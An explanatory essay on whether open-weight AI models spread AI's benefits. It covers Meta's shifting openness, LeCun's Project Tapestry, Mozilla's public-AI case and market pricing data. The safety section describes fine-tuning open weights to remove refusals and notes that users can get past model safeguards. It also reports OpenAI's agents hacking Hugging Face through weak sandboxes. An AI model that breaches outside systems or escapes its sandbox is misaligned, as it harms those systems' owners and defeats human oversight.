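# Do open-weight AI models spread the benefits of AI?

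## What are open weights, and why does Zuckerberg say they benefit everyone?

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download and run on machines they choose. Llama, from Facebook's owner Meta, was the best-known early family. Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi are more recent. Chinese developers now dominate this part of the market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026). A closed model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is available only through the developer's service or one the developer has licensed.

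Since 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued that open weights will spread the gains from AI and stop a few companies from holding all the power over it. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, have made related arguments. Critics reply that the gains still go to whoever owns the chips, the data centres and the routes to customers.

### Weights and licences

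An open-weight model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, that people can download. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the weights to calculate how likely each possible next token is. The developer sets the weights through training, which means running enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusting the weights when its predictions are off. Inference means running the finished model to get answers, and every token of every answer needs a new calculation. Training and inference both take compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. People without suitable machines can pay a host, a company that runs open-weight models and sells access to them, normally at a price per million tokens. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data, such as a hospital's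 discharge letters.

Many people, including Zuckerberg, call open-weight models "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires much more than released weights. Under version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, everyone must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. The developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The raw data can stay private where the law forbids sharing it, as with medical records. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the organisation's set of answers to common questions, reports that when volunteers tested existing models against the definition, OLMo, from the research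 institute AI2, passed and Llama 2 failed.

Llama's licence would be a problem even if Meta published everything else. The *Llama 3.1 Community License* and *Llama 3.2 Community License* both require any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to ask Meta for a separate licence. Companies that pass that number later are exempt, so the rule mostly affects Meta's competitors. Everyone else must follow Meta's acceptable-use policy. The Open Source Initiative objects in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that these terms limit what people may use the model for, discriminate between users and, in newer versions, shut out people in the European Union.

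### Four meanings of "benefits"

In this debate, "benefits" can mean at least four things, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

- Use: getting answers from a capable model, cheaply or for nothing.
- Adaptation: changing a model to suit one's own language, trade or data.
- Control: having a say over how a model behaves, where it runs and whether it stays available.
- Income: earning money from AI, through wages, profits or a return on something one owns.

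A student with a free chatbot account can use the model but gets little else from it. A company that fine-tunes Llama on rented servers can use the model, adapt it and control it to a fair degree, and it pays part of whatever it earns to the owner of the servers.

### The letter of July 2024

Zuckerberg published his open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, with the release of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights and was the largest model Meta had released.

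Zuckerberg begins with the operating system Unix. The big technology companies each had their own closed version of it, but Linux, which was free and open, overtook them. He says developers first adopted Linux because they could modify it and it cost less, and that over time it became more advanced and more secure than its closed rivals. He expects AI to develop the same way.

The comparison with Linux supports the claim that open weights let people adapt models and use them cheaply, but it is weaker than it looks. Linux is source code that people write, so outsiders can write the next version. The Open Source Initiative also notes that developers can read the Linux kernel and reliably rebuild it, whereas a language model gets its abilities from training, which even its creators find hard to repeat. People who hold the weights of Llama 3.1 can make variants of it, but to make its successor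 they would need training data, training code and an enormous amount of compute.

Zuckerberg then lists five needs that he says he hears about from developers, chief executives and officials.

1. Organisations want to train, fine-tune and distil their own models. (Distilling means training a small model on the outputs of a large one.) A phone app and a research laboratory need models of different sizes. This is adaptation.
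2. They do not want to depend on a supplier who can change the model, alter the terms or cut them off. This is control.
3. They want to keep sensitive data off other companies' servers, which is also control.
4. They want a model that is affordable to run. Zuckerberg says developers can run Llama 3.1 405B on their own infrastructure at roughly half the cost of using a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. This is use.
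5. They want to invest in the system that will be the standard for the long term. This supports use and adaptation, but only if good new versions of Llama keep coming.

The half-price figure applies to people who have their own infrastructure. At two bytes per weight, a common format, 405 billion weights take up about 810 gigabytes of memory. Ordinary computers in 2024 had far less, so in practice "own infrastructure" meant a set of specialised servers. A bank could get the saving directly, but a village school could get it only if a hosting company passed it on. Price data is needed to check whether that happened.

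Zuckerberg is unusually frank in the letter about Meta's own interests. He complains that Meta had to build its apps within Apple's rules, and he does not want to depend on a competitor again for AI. If other companies build tools and chips around Llama, Meta gets the improvements too. He expects competition to stay so close that Meta gives up little of its lead by releasing any one model. Meta also does not sell access to models, so releasing Llama does not undercut its revenue as a similar release would undercut OpenAI's.

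This benefits only Meta, but it is the reason to believe that the company will keep giving its models away. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024), published the same week, reported a less flattering explanation from doubters, who thought that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field with a free model. The two accounts are compatible. In both, Meta gives models away because it has little to lose by doing so, and that could change.

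Zuckerberg turns to the rest of the world only after this. He argues that open models will give more people access to AI's benefits and opportunities, keep power from concentrating in a small number of companies, and let society deploy the technology more evenly and safely (whether open models are safer is a separate dispute). He has in mind start-ups, universities and countries that cannot afford to build a leading model from scratch. There is a strong case that open models help these groups use and adapt AI, and some case that they give them more control over it. He says least about income. A free model helps by removing one cost of starting a business, but the founder still needs machines and customers, and Zuckerberg offers no argument that the profits will be widely spread.

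### What Meta did next

In the letter, Zuckerberg also predicted that Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry from 2025, but they did not. By April 2026 Meta had moved on from Llama, which had met a "middling reaction" from users and in independent rankings, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In August an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026), said Meta had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all keep their leading models closed. In October 2026 Meta announced that it could compete at the frontier, as Fried (2026) reported in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, but the models it announced were closed.

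In July 2025, a year after the letter, Zuckerberg published another on "superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. He still wanted to share the benefits as broadly as possible, but he now cited new safety concerns and wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". SiliconANGLE's *Zuckerberg outlines Meta’s vision for AI superintelligence* (2025) described this as a pullback, and noted that he planned to deliver superintelligence to billions of people through Meta's own products.

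Muse Spark, the first model from Meta's new Superintelligence Labs, came out in April 2026 as a closed model. Zuckerberg promised that open ones would follow, and on 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model that can run on a personal computer. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters (roughly, weights) and an Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence with very few conditions.

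The much larger Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Seven outside platforms offered it from the first day. Meta says the model also runs on two Apple Mac Studio desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each, which are expensive for a household but cheap for a small firm that wants to keep its data in the building. The licence is less generous than Glimmer's. Its "limited commercial terms" let "many developers" use the model for free, which implies that some will have to pay or negotiate.

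Meta is again giving away something substantial, but three days before it released Muse Spark Open in October 2026, it launched a stronger series and kept the weights private. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls the models in that series the company's "most capable". Kitson reports that Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. In July 2024, by contrast, the free model was the biggest one Meta had released.

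Meta's business has changed as well. It offers Muse Wonder through the Meta Model API, a service that lets other companies' software send requests to Meta's models. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* lists this kind of access at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens, a discount rate for customers who let Meta train on whatever they send and receive. Because Meta now sells access to models, the strongest reason Zuckerberg gave in 2024 for trusting its openness is weaker. The reason still has some force, since Meta opened a version of Muse Spark while it was selling access to Muse Spark. It may have done so because it had a better model to sell by then.

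These reversals change little from day to day for a company that built its product on Llama 3.1, because Meta cannot alter or delete copies of the weights on other people's machines. Customers of a closed model don't have that control. But downloading one model doesn't entitle a company to the next. Meta closed its new series, partly reopened it and then held back the top tier, all for its own reasons, and Llama's users had no say. Switching to another open-weight developer, most likely a Chinese one, would reduce the problem, but they would then depend on that company's decisions.

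### From open weights to free agents

Zuckerberg published a much longer statement, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, on the same day as Glimmer. In it he keeps the 2024 letter's aim of spreading power widely but changes the main means of achieving it.

Zuckerberg argues that people have conflicting values, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, and that the greatest danger is one company, government or AI system holding most of the power. In Axios' *Zuckerberg*, which draws on an interview, he says he worries more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others raise. His remedy is a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would win cases they ought to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity and business.

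The lawyer example works only if the lawyers are about equally good, and under Zuckerberg's plan they would not be. Everyone would get a free version, but people who want more compute would pay for it at prices set by auction. He also expects police and armed forces to have more compute than the public and, in some cases, more advanced models. Giving everyone a lawyer, even if some lawyers are better than others, might still be better than only the rich having one, but this is a weaker claim than saying that open weights create a balance of power, and it needs a separate argument.

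In 2024 Zuckerberg's plan was for people to download the model, but in his 2026 essay they get it mainly through Meta. He promises everyone a personal agent (an AI that carries out tasks for its user around the clock), creative tools, business tools and a tutor, with free versions for billions of people. He still wants American open models to lead the world, opposes restrictions on foreign ones and credits open systems with better security. But when he sets out Meta's commitments near the end, he puts delivering agents first and gives open source a short paragraph, which ends with a promise to "resume releasing some open source models soon".

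A free AI agent inside an app people already have may well put AI to wider use than open weights would, since very few people will ever download 816 billion parameters. But it gives them much less control. Zuckerberg offers a private mode in which even Meta cannot see a user's information, which would address the concern about data he listed in 2024, and he has given Meta's board the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models. Yet people who rely on the agent still depend on Meta, which can change the model, alter the terms or end the service. In 2024, Zuckerberg counted escape from that kind of dependence among the main attractions of open weights. He now says the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Meta has not done that with Muse Wonder, since outsiders can use it, but they cannot run it themselves,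 as his 2024 argument required.

Zuckerberg predicts more small businesses and more employment, because people with capable agents will be able to start companies without raising money or hiring large teams. The essay's most concrete example of a financial gain is the $50,000 bonus that teachers in Richland Parish, Louisiana, received this year out of the extra tax revenue from a large data centre Meta is building there. But the parish would have received that revenue whether or not Meta had released any weights.

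## Why do LeCun and Mozilla say open AI spreads control?

Yann LeCun wants open weights mainly to spread control over what AI assistants tell people. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, when he left to co-found AMI Labs, a Paris start-up.

### LeCun's argument

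LeCun gave a full version of his argument in a speech in New York on 23 June 2026. Going by the United Nations transcript, it runs roughly like this:

1. People increasingly get their information through AI assistants instead of from primary sources or libraries, and before long they will get nearly all of it that way.
2. Every AI system is biased.
3. A handful of companies on the US West Coast and in China make the leading assistants and keep them proprietary.
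4. If that continues, a few companies' biases will shape what most of the world learns, which is dangerous for languages, cultures, political debate and democracy.
5. Most countries lack the money, machines or talent to build a good model of their own.
6. They should therefore build an open model together, which anyone can fine-tune for their own people. The world needs many different assistants for the same reason it needs a varied press.

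LeCun argues that people gain control over AI by adapting it. Price plays almost no part in his argument. If ChatGPT were free for everyone, he would have more to worry about, because more people would depend on it.

LeCun told his audience that he had been promoting the idea for almost three years, which dates it to 2023, when Llama was new. He took it to the UN Security Council about 18 months before the speech and tried to persuade Meta's leaders to play a large part, which "didn't quite fly". The CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026) reports that by January 2026 he was telling a British parliamentary group that Meta had lost ground as a provider of open systems. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that in July he said the West no longer had any credible provider of open AI platforms. That was too pessimistic, since Meta released Muse Spark Open three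 months later. But planners in a country that had relied on Llama would have had reason to worry that year, and LeCun now wants a model that doesn't depend on one company's goodwill.

The best evidence for LeCun's worry about foreign suppliers came that June, when the US government blocked foreigners from using Fable and Mythos 5, Anthropic's most advanced models. LeCun compared this to banning the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). Sergio Gago, chief technology officer of the software company Cloudera, spoke after LeCun at the UN and said that organisations that thought they had bought a capability had only rented permission to use it. The models came back on 1 July, but no government could have blocked a hospital in Lyon in the same way from using weights it was already running on its own servers.

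The comparison with the press is weaker. Newspapers differ because they have separate owners, editors and reporters. A hundred assistants fine-tuned from one shared model would have separate owners, but they would probably share many of the same gaps and mistakes. They would be rather like a hundred newspapers that write their own editorials but print the same news agency's reports, which is still better than having only three newspapers.

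LeCun also says that people will use the best system available. If so, a Vietnamese assistant that knows Vietnamese history well but is worse at maths homework will lose customers to ChatGPT, and many assistants will exist but few will be widely used. So his plan needs a shared model that matches the closed leaders. He thinks it could beat them because it would learn from archives and languages that no single company can obtain. That is possible, but nobody has shown that such a model would perform better.

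LeCun expects the economics of AI to follow those of the internet. In the 1990s, people ran websites on proprietary machines and operating systems, but within a few years cheap standard hardware and open-source software had replaced these. He also said at a workshop in May that infrastructure tends to become open over time, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*. Another of his examples, the mobile phone, supports his argument less well. Most phones do run on open-source code, but Google still controls the app store and services that most makers of Android phones outside China rely on.

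He says much less about who would earn the income. In the discussion after his speech, he said that investors are subsidising AI at present, so either prices must rise or the cost of inference must fall a long way. He said inference would have to become 20 to 100 times cheaper to give Indian farmers smart glasses that can diagnose a crop disease. He was also "secretly crossing" his fingers for a crash that would leave many chips idle, because training his own company's models would then cost less. These remarks are about what AI will cost and don't address who will earn the money once models are cheap.

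### Project Tapestry

LeCun's remedy is Project Tapestry, which he started with colleagues at the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations. He is its chief science adviser. On the AI Alliance's website for the project, *Project Tapestry*, he concedes: "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process." When the AI Alliance launched the project, it similarly said that open-weight models have widened access, but that the institutions that create them still choose the training data, the objectives and the design.

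Tapestry is meant to let many institutions train a shared model together through federated learning. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own machines, using its own data, and sends the changed weights to a central hub. The hub combines everyone's weights and sends back an improved model, and the cycle repeats. Sensitive data stays with each participant. Any participant can also turn the shared model into a version that it owns outright.

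The simplest way to combine weights is to average them. Suppose the shared model has only two weights, 1.0 and 2.0. An Indian participant trains it on Hindi texts and ends up with 1.4 and 2.0. An Australian participant trains it on different texts and ends up with 1.0 and 1.6. The hub averages each weight, which gives 1.2 and 1.8, and both participants start the next round from there. The new weights reflect both sets of texts, though neither participant has seen the other's.

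Each participant's change has also shrunk by half. If the hub counts India three times as heavily because it trained on three times as much text, the result is 1.3 and 1.9, and Australia keeps only a quarter of its change. With fifty participants, a small country could change the shared model very little unless others pushed in the same direction. Whoever sets the averaging rule therefore has a lot of power. The AI Alliance says contributors will get "governance input" and the technical integration will be centralised, but the details are not yet settled. A small country's strongest protection is its right to fine-tune its own version afterwards.

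The AI Alliance published the first results on 1 September 2026. The participants included BharatGen, an Indian project that builds models for the country's languages, and Monash University in Australia. Four sites across India, Australia and the United States trained shared models by exchanging only weights. When one site lost its connection, the others kept training. But when the sites merged their weights half as often over the same total amount of training, the result was about a third worse. Frequent merging is harder on slow networks, which are common in the places Tapestry most wants to include. Unequal machines also caused trouble. The Indian site had more chips and a better network than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and took in only a couple of its partner's updates.

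Another result is more worrying for LeCun's argument, which relies on people being able to take a common model and give it their own culture. In a first attempt at this, the team continued training a model on culturally specific material. The model then gave different answers to surveys about values, but its behaviour in open-ended use hardly changed. The experiment was small, and closing this gap is one of the goals of the project's next stage. Even so, countries shouldn't assume that a bit of extra training will give them an assistant with local values.

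The list of members is respectable but has few large funders. It includes Flower Labs, Aitomatic and Stony Brook University. OpenMined, the web archive Common Crawl and the mobile operators' association GSMA joined for the stage that began in September. LeCun said that the opening workshop in Paris was attended by groups from the European Union, Japan, Korea, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere, and by the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Intel. In October the AI Alliance announced wider work with Vietnam and India, in *Project Tapestry Gains Momentum for Sovereign AI During UNGA Week* (2026).

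The project aims to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026, and to attempt a frontier model in summer 2027 or later if it has the compute, data and money. Its roadmap doesn't include a figure for the compute, but Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, gives a rough idea. Meta reported that training it took about 31 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, so a consortium running 1,000 of those chips day and night would need about three and a half years to train an equivalent model. At the UN event, Amandeep Gill, the under-secretary-general who leads its work on technology, said that countries with a combined population of 5 billion have about 5% of the compute available for training.

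The AI Alliance says Tapestry plans to build on someone else's open-weight model until it has enough compute. Chinese developers make most of the good ones, so that model could well be Chinese. In that case, the countries that adapt it would start with the kind of foreign bias LeCun wants to escape.

Tapestry is also in some tension with LeCun's work at AMI Labs. He thinks large language models are a dead end for human-level AI, and AMI Labs is instead building "world models", which learn to predict the consequences of actions. He told the UN that many countries have perhaps already lost the race to build language models. He sees room for international cooperation on both kinds of AI, but a finance minister might reasonably ask why the country should pay to help build language models when LeCun himself has moved on to another approach.

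### Mozilla and public AI

Mozilla shares LeCun's worry about a few companies controlling AI, but it puts more weight on public money and institutions. Nik Marda, Jasmine Sun and Mark Surman set out its position in a September 2024 paper, *Public AI*. They define public AI by three features. It creates public goods, such as open models and datasets that anyone can use. It has a public orientation, meaning it starts from people's needs, especially those the market neglects. And it favours public uses, such as medical research that would never make a profit.

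Releasing weights only partly meets this definition. Llama was a limited public good, but Meta alone decided what it was for and when to stop. The definition also helps explain why public money matters. A developer that gives away its weights, data and code can't easily charge for them, so a company will usually do it only if it makes money some other way, and a lot of useful work doesn't offer one.

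Mozilla now has figures to support this. It says its 2026 research found that open models handle about a third of real-world AI use but take only 4% of the revenue. Mozilla regards this as a failure because so little money goes back to the people who make open models. But we would also expect this gap if open models were saving their users a lot of money. Over time, though, the low income could reduce use as well, if developers can't afford to make the next model.

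In Switzerland, two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre built Apertus, which was released in September 2025. The largest version has 70 billion weights, about a twelfth as many as Muse Spark Open. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes that the consortium trained the model on public supercomputers and published the weights, the data and the training code. Outsiders can therefore see how the model was made and, with enough compute, make their own, which nobody could do with Llama. The drawback is quality. LeCun says national models in general are good but not great, and that people will choose something better when they can get it.

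In another of Krikorian's examples, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand is building speech models for the Māori language, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. The Māori speakers have control because they restrict who can use their data and how, which complicates the link between openness and control. Tapestry's participants hold back their sensitive data for a similar reason. A small community that gives away everything might help outsiders more than itself.

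Mozilla's president, Surman (2026), calls in *Mozilla President* for an open-source coalition of "middle powers" outside the US and China, such as Canada and the members of the European Union. He points to the EU's commitments to support open-source alternatives, back start-ups and write purchasing guidelines that favour open source. Government purchasing may be the most useful of these, because it gives developers steady customers as well as grants. Surman also cites research that values open-source software at $8.8 trillion, based on an estimate that companies would otherwise have to spend 3.5 times as much on software. Most of that benefit is money companies saved, so the figure is little evidence of whether volunteers who wrote the software got paid.

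Mozilla has an interest here, since it makes open-source AI tools and runs a fund that invests in technology companies, but it is candid about the weaknesses of open models. In its survey of developers, 79% used open models, but only 51% had put one into a working product or service, compared with 63% for closed models. Mozilla blames a lack of good tools and support, because large companies were barely more likely than small ones to get open models into use. That's plausible, although developers most often named the cost of infrastructure or compute as a difficulty (27%).

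Mozilla also argues that control is moving from the model to the "harness", the software around it that determines what an AI agent can see, remember and do. If so, a company could run open weights inside a closed harness and have little more control than an ordinary ChatGPT customer. Gago made a similar complaint at the UN, saying that an open model that runs on proprietary data formats and cloud services is still a locked system with "an open door painted into it".

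Krikorian traces Mozilla's origins to one company's attempt to control how people reached the web, which an open community defeated. He was referring to Microsoft, whose Internet Explorer once dominated browsing. American and European competition authorities also helped by taking action against Microsoft. Open code made it easier to replace Microsoft as the dominant company, but Google then took its place. Most people now browse with Google's Chrome, which is built largely on open-source code.

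### Dangerous uses

Critics of open weights have a powerful safety argument. The developer of a closed model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse, ban a customer and quickly fix a fault for every user. Once the weights are public, anyone with modest resources can fine-tune the model to stop refusing and run it unmonitored. If researchers find six months later that the model can help someone build a biological weapon, the developer can't recall the copies. Waiting leaves the developer free to release the weights later, which is a good reason to wait when the possible harm is very large, even if it is unlikely.

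LeCun thinks this exaggerates the dangers. He told the UN that language models almost never provide information that isn't already in a textbook or library, and that making a biological weapon is incredibly complicated even with a recipe. Keeping a model closed doesn't make it safe, because users can get almost any language model to answer questions it should refuse. In cybersecurity, a model that finds weaknesses also helps people fix them, and he is certain that defenders outnumber attackers and are more capable. He calls restricting access "medieval obscurantism" and says it would certainly do harm, because a few companies would control what billions of people learn.

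He is right that closed models' safeguards sometimes fail, but they are still worth having, and a closed developer can repair them. His reply is weakest on cyberattacks. In the same speech he said that language models can invent new things in two fields, mathematics and coding, because a computer can check the results automatically. Breaking into computer systems is largely a matter of code, and an attacker can test an attack by trying it. His exception therefore includes one of the fields where critics are most worried.

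In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed-off environments in which companies test agents. He may be right about the cause, but his solution is for the people running the agents to be careful, and after an open release anyone could run them.

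Supporters of open weights often point to open-source software. Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) notes that most of the internet and some US military systems rely on such software. Supporters have also announced an Open Secure AI Alliance to build and share safety tools, according to Tech Policy Press' *Is open source AI really the dangerous path*. Open software is often secure because outsiders find its bugs and users install the fixes. Fixes don't work the same way for a dangerous ability in a model, because an attacker who wants the ability will never install a fix that removes it.

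The lag between closed and open models may help defenders more. Mozilla estimates that open models reach a given level of ability about four months after closed ones. If closed developers give defenders early access, the defenders have roughly that long to find and fix weak points before everyone has a similar tool. That is tight but useful for fixing software, and of little use against a new disease, because vaccines and stockpiles usually take longer. The case for keeping weights closed is therefore much stronger for models that give real help with biological weapons than for models that are only good at finding bugs.

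LeCun tends to describe the alternative as a ban on open-source AI, and Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A government could instead restrict only models that fail specific tests for dangerous abilities. LeCun warned the British parliamentary group that regulating research and development would let the big technology companies shape the rules in their own favor, and expensive tests could have that effect if small developers had to pay for them. But he also told the UN that many uses in farming and similar fields need only small models, some of which can run locally. These small models could stay open under a narrow rule. The rule would most hurt countries that want a frontier model nobody else can switch off.

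## Have open weights made AI cheaper and more widely used?

Open weights ought to make AI cheaper because anyone with enough chips can sell access to the same model. Suppose a company's software processes a billion tokens a month, and running an open model for it costs a host $400 in compute. The first host charges $1,000. A second host downloads the same weights and charges $700, then a third charges $500. The price settles there because a host charging much less couldn't cover its other costs. A closed model of similar ability costs $3,000. Its developer may spend no more on compute than the hosts do, but nobody else can sell the model without permission. The company saves $2,500 a month by choosing the open model.

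Part of the $3,000 probably pays for training, which the $500 doesn't cover. Open models are cheap partly because Meta, the Chinese developer DeepSeek or another developer has already paid to train them and mostly doesn't charge the hosts for it.

### Prices in 2025

Two groups of economists studied this question using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of open and closed models. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) combined OpenRouter's prices and token counts for May to September 2025 with public test scores. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used OpenRouter data from a longer period and added records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

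Both groups found that open models were much cheaper. Nagle and Yue weighted each model by usage and found that closed models cost about six times as much per token as open ones. Demirer and colleagues compared models with the same score on a combined index of ability tests, and the open ones were about 87% cheaper. Zuckerberg had promised a smaller saving of half, but he was talking about people who run a model on their own machines.

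Competition among hosts seems to be a big part of why open models are cheaper. In 2025 customers could get DeepSeek-V3, a popular open model, from 16 hosts, but GPT-5 only from OpenAI and Microsoft. Anthropic sold Claude Sonnet 4 through five channels, all at the same price. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 hosts and other sellers on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 in December 2025. Yet 137 open models had only one host, and just 14 had ten or more. A lone host can't charge whatever it likes, because a rival could download the weights and offer the same model, but customers get the full benefit of competition mainly on popular models.

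It is harder to tell whether open models have also forced closed developers to charge less. Nagle and Yue think they probably have, but can't show it. Demirer and colleagues found that closed developers usually keep a model at its launch price and release the next version at about the same price. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of OpenRouter's price list, found that closed models cost a median of 5.6 times as much as open ones in November 2026, with no measurable change in the gap since 2023.

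The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen. A model as good as GPT-4, the leading model in 2023, became about a thousand times cheaper over two years. Open weights contributed to this, but better chips, better methods and competition among closed developers would have lowered prices anyway.

### The missing $25 billion

Customers on OpenRouter mostly used closed models, even though open ones were cheaper. In Nagle and Yue's data, closed models had about 80% of the tokens and over 95% of the revenue. Their lead in ability was too small to easily explain this. Open models scored about 90% as high on the main tests and typically caught up with the closed leader within three to six months. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the average time to catch up fell from 27 weeks in early 2024 to 13 weeks in early 2025. One version of Alibaba's Qwen beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on both science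 and coding tests at about a tenth of the price, but people used GPT-4.1 far more.

Nagle and Yue estimated what customers were giving up:

1. For each week of summer 2025, they checked whether each closed model had an open rival that was both cheaper and better on a given test.
2. If it did, they moved all of the closed model's tokens to the rival and counted the difference in price as a saving. Customers would have spent between 57.4% and 80% less, depending on the test and on how the authors chose among several rivals. The median was 70.6%.
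3. They applied that percentage to the whole market for this kind of access, which they put at $35.1 billion in 2025, using a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. The result is $24.8 billion.

Using the lowest percentage with the same market gives $20.1 billion. The top of their range, $48.3 billion, uses the highest percentage and a market of $60.4 billion, which they worked out from estimates of OpenAI's revenue.

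These estimates extrapolate a long way from a marketplace with just under 1% of the business, and Nagle and Yue say they are order-of-magnitude estimates. They argue that OpenRouter attracts people who like trying different models, so customers elsewhere probably miss even more savings. But the calculation counts only price and test scores. A bank might pay extra for a supplier it can hold legally liable, or for a model that makes fewer embarrassing mistakes than its scores suggest. A company that has spent months tuning its software to one model has to spend money to switch. Some customers distrust Chinese models or hosts they have never heard of. These are real reasons not to switch, and only some of the other explanations, such as not knowing that a better model exists, mean that customers are wasting money.

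The simulation also assumes that both models need the same number of tokens for a job. If the open model in the invented example needed twice as many, the company would pay $1,000 and save $2,000. The $24.8 billion is best read as an unknown mix of the value customers place on everything the tests leave out and the extra they pay out of habit or ignorance.

The Azure data suggest that habit affects which models companies use. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of the companies on Azure used a single model in any given month, and most of the others used one model for over 90% of their work. However, the only widely used models on Azure at the time were OpenAI's, so Azure customers had less reason than OpenRouter customers to try other models.

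Nagle and Yue also ran the calculation in reverse, which better measures what open weights had achieved so far. If open models disappeared and their users had to switch to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, they would together pay $350 million to $1.23 billion more a year. The figure is small because few people used open models and Google and others already sold cheap closed ones. It leaves out people who run models on their own machines, and any downward pressure that open models put on closed models' prices. Even so, open weights had probably saved paying customers far less in 2025 than the discount suggests.

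### The surge of 2026

Use has changed a lot since then. Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, runs AI Gateway, a service similar to OpenRouter. The figures below come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) for April to July, and from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026) for August.

| 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
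|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

By October open models were above 70% of tokens, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

OpenRouter also shifted toward open models. According to Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Chinese open models went from a small fraction of its use in March to more than half by the summer. In one snapshot of its rankings, open models of all kinds had 69% of the tokens. The figure of "under 9%" of spending is for Vercel, not OpenRouter, and comes from July, when open models had only 36% of Vercel's tokens.

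Both platforms' counting methods also affect the results. For its July shares, Vercel counted only four developers as "open", all Chinese companies that serve their own models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. It left out Qwen, Llama and anything else that independent hosts sell, so the true share was higher. It also valued every request at the list price, regardless of what the customer paid. On OpenRouter, free promotions have inflated the totals for some open models, including MiniMax M2.5, according to Dataconomy.

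More importantly, neither platform's data includes people who use ChatGPT or companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Open models could handle 70% of Vercel's tokens and still be a small part of all AI use. Lambert (2026), who maintains a public dashboard of the available measurements, calls them "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?*

In August, open models accounted for 56% of the tokens on Vercel but only 14% of the spending, because the average closed token cost nearly eight times as much as the average open one.

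The models were also used for different jobs. DeepSeek's models handled nearly a third of Vercel's coding tokens in July, but Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the spending. DeepSeek's cheapest model, V4 Flash, cost about a sixteenth of the average price per token and handled nearly a fifth of all tokens. Two other open models released that summer, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models and accounted for nearly all of the jump in open models' share of spending.

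AI became cheaper for Vercel's customers. The average price per token fell 13.6% in July, and *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports a further fall of 23.2% in August. Vercel calculates that all of July's fall came from customers choosing cheaper models, because the average would hardly have changed with June's mix of models. Some of those cheaper models were closed, such as OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano. A quarter of regular customers cut their cost per token by more than 30%, but another quarter paid at least 20% more per token, typically because they had switched from very cheap models to more expensive ones. Total spending rose 37%.

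### Are more people using AI?

Token use can rise without more people using AI. An AI agent that spends an hour fixing software can use more tokens than a student who asks questions for a month. When Kimi K3 came out, a typical request to it used about twelve times as many tokens as a request to the older K2.5. In June, open models accounted for 29% of the tokens on Vercel, but only about one in eight of its enterprise customers used one in a finished product, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). A few heavy users probably generate much of the open-model volume.

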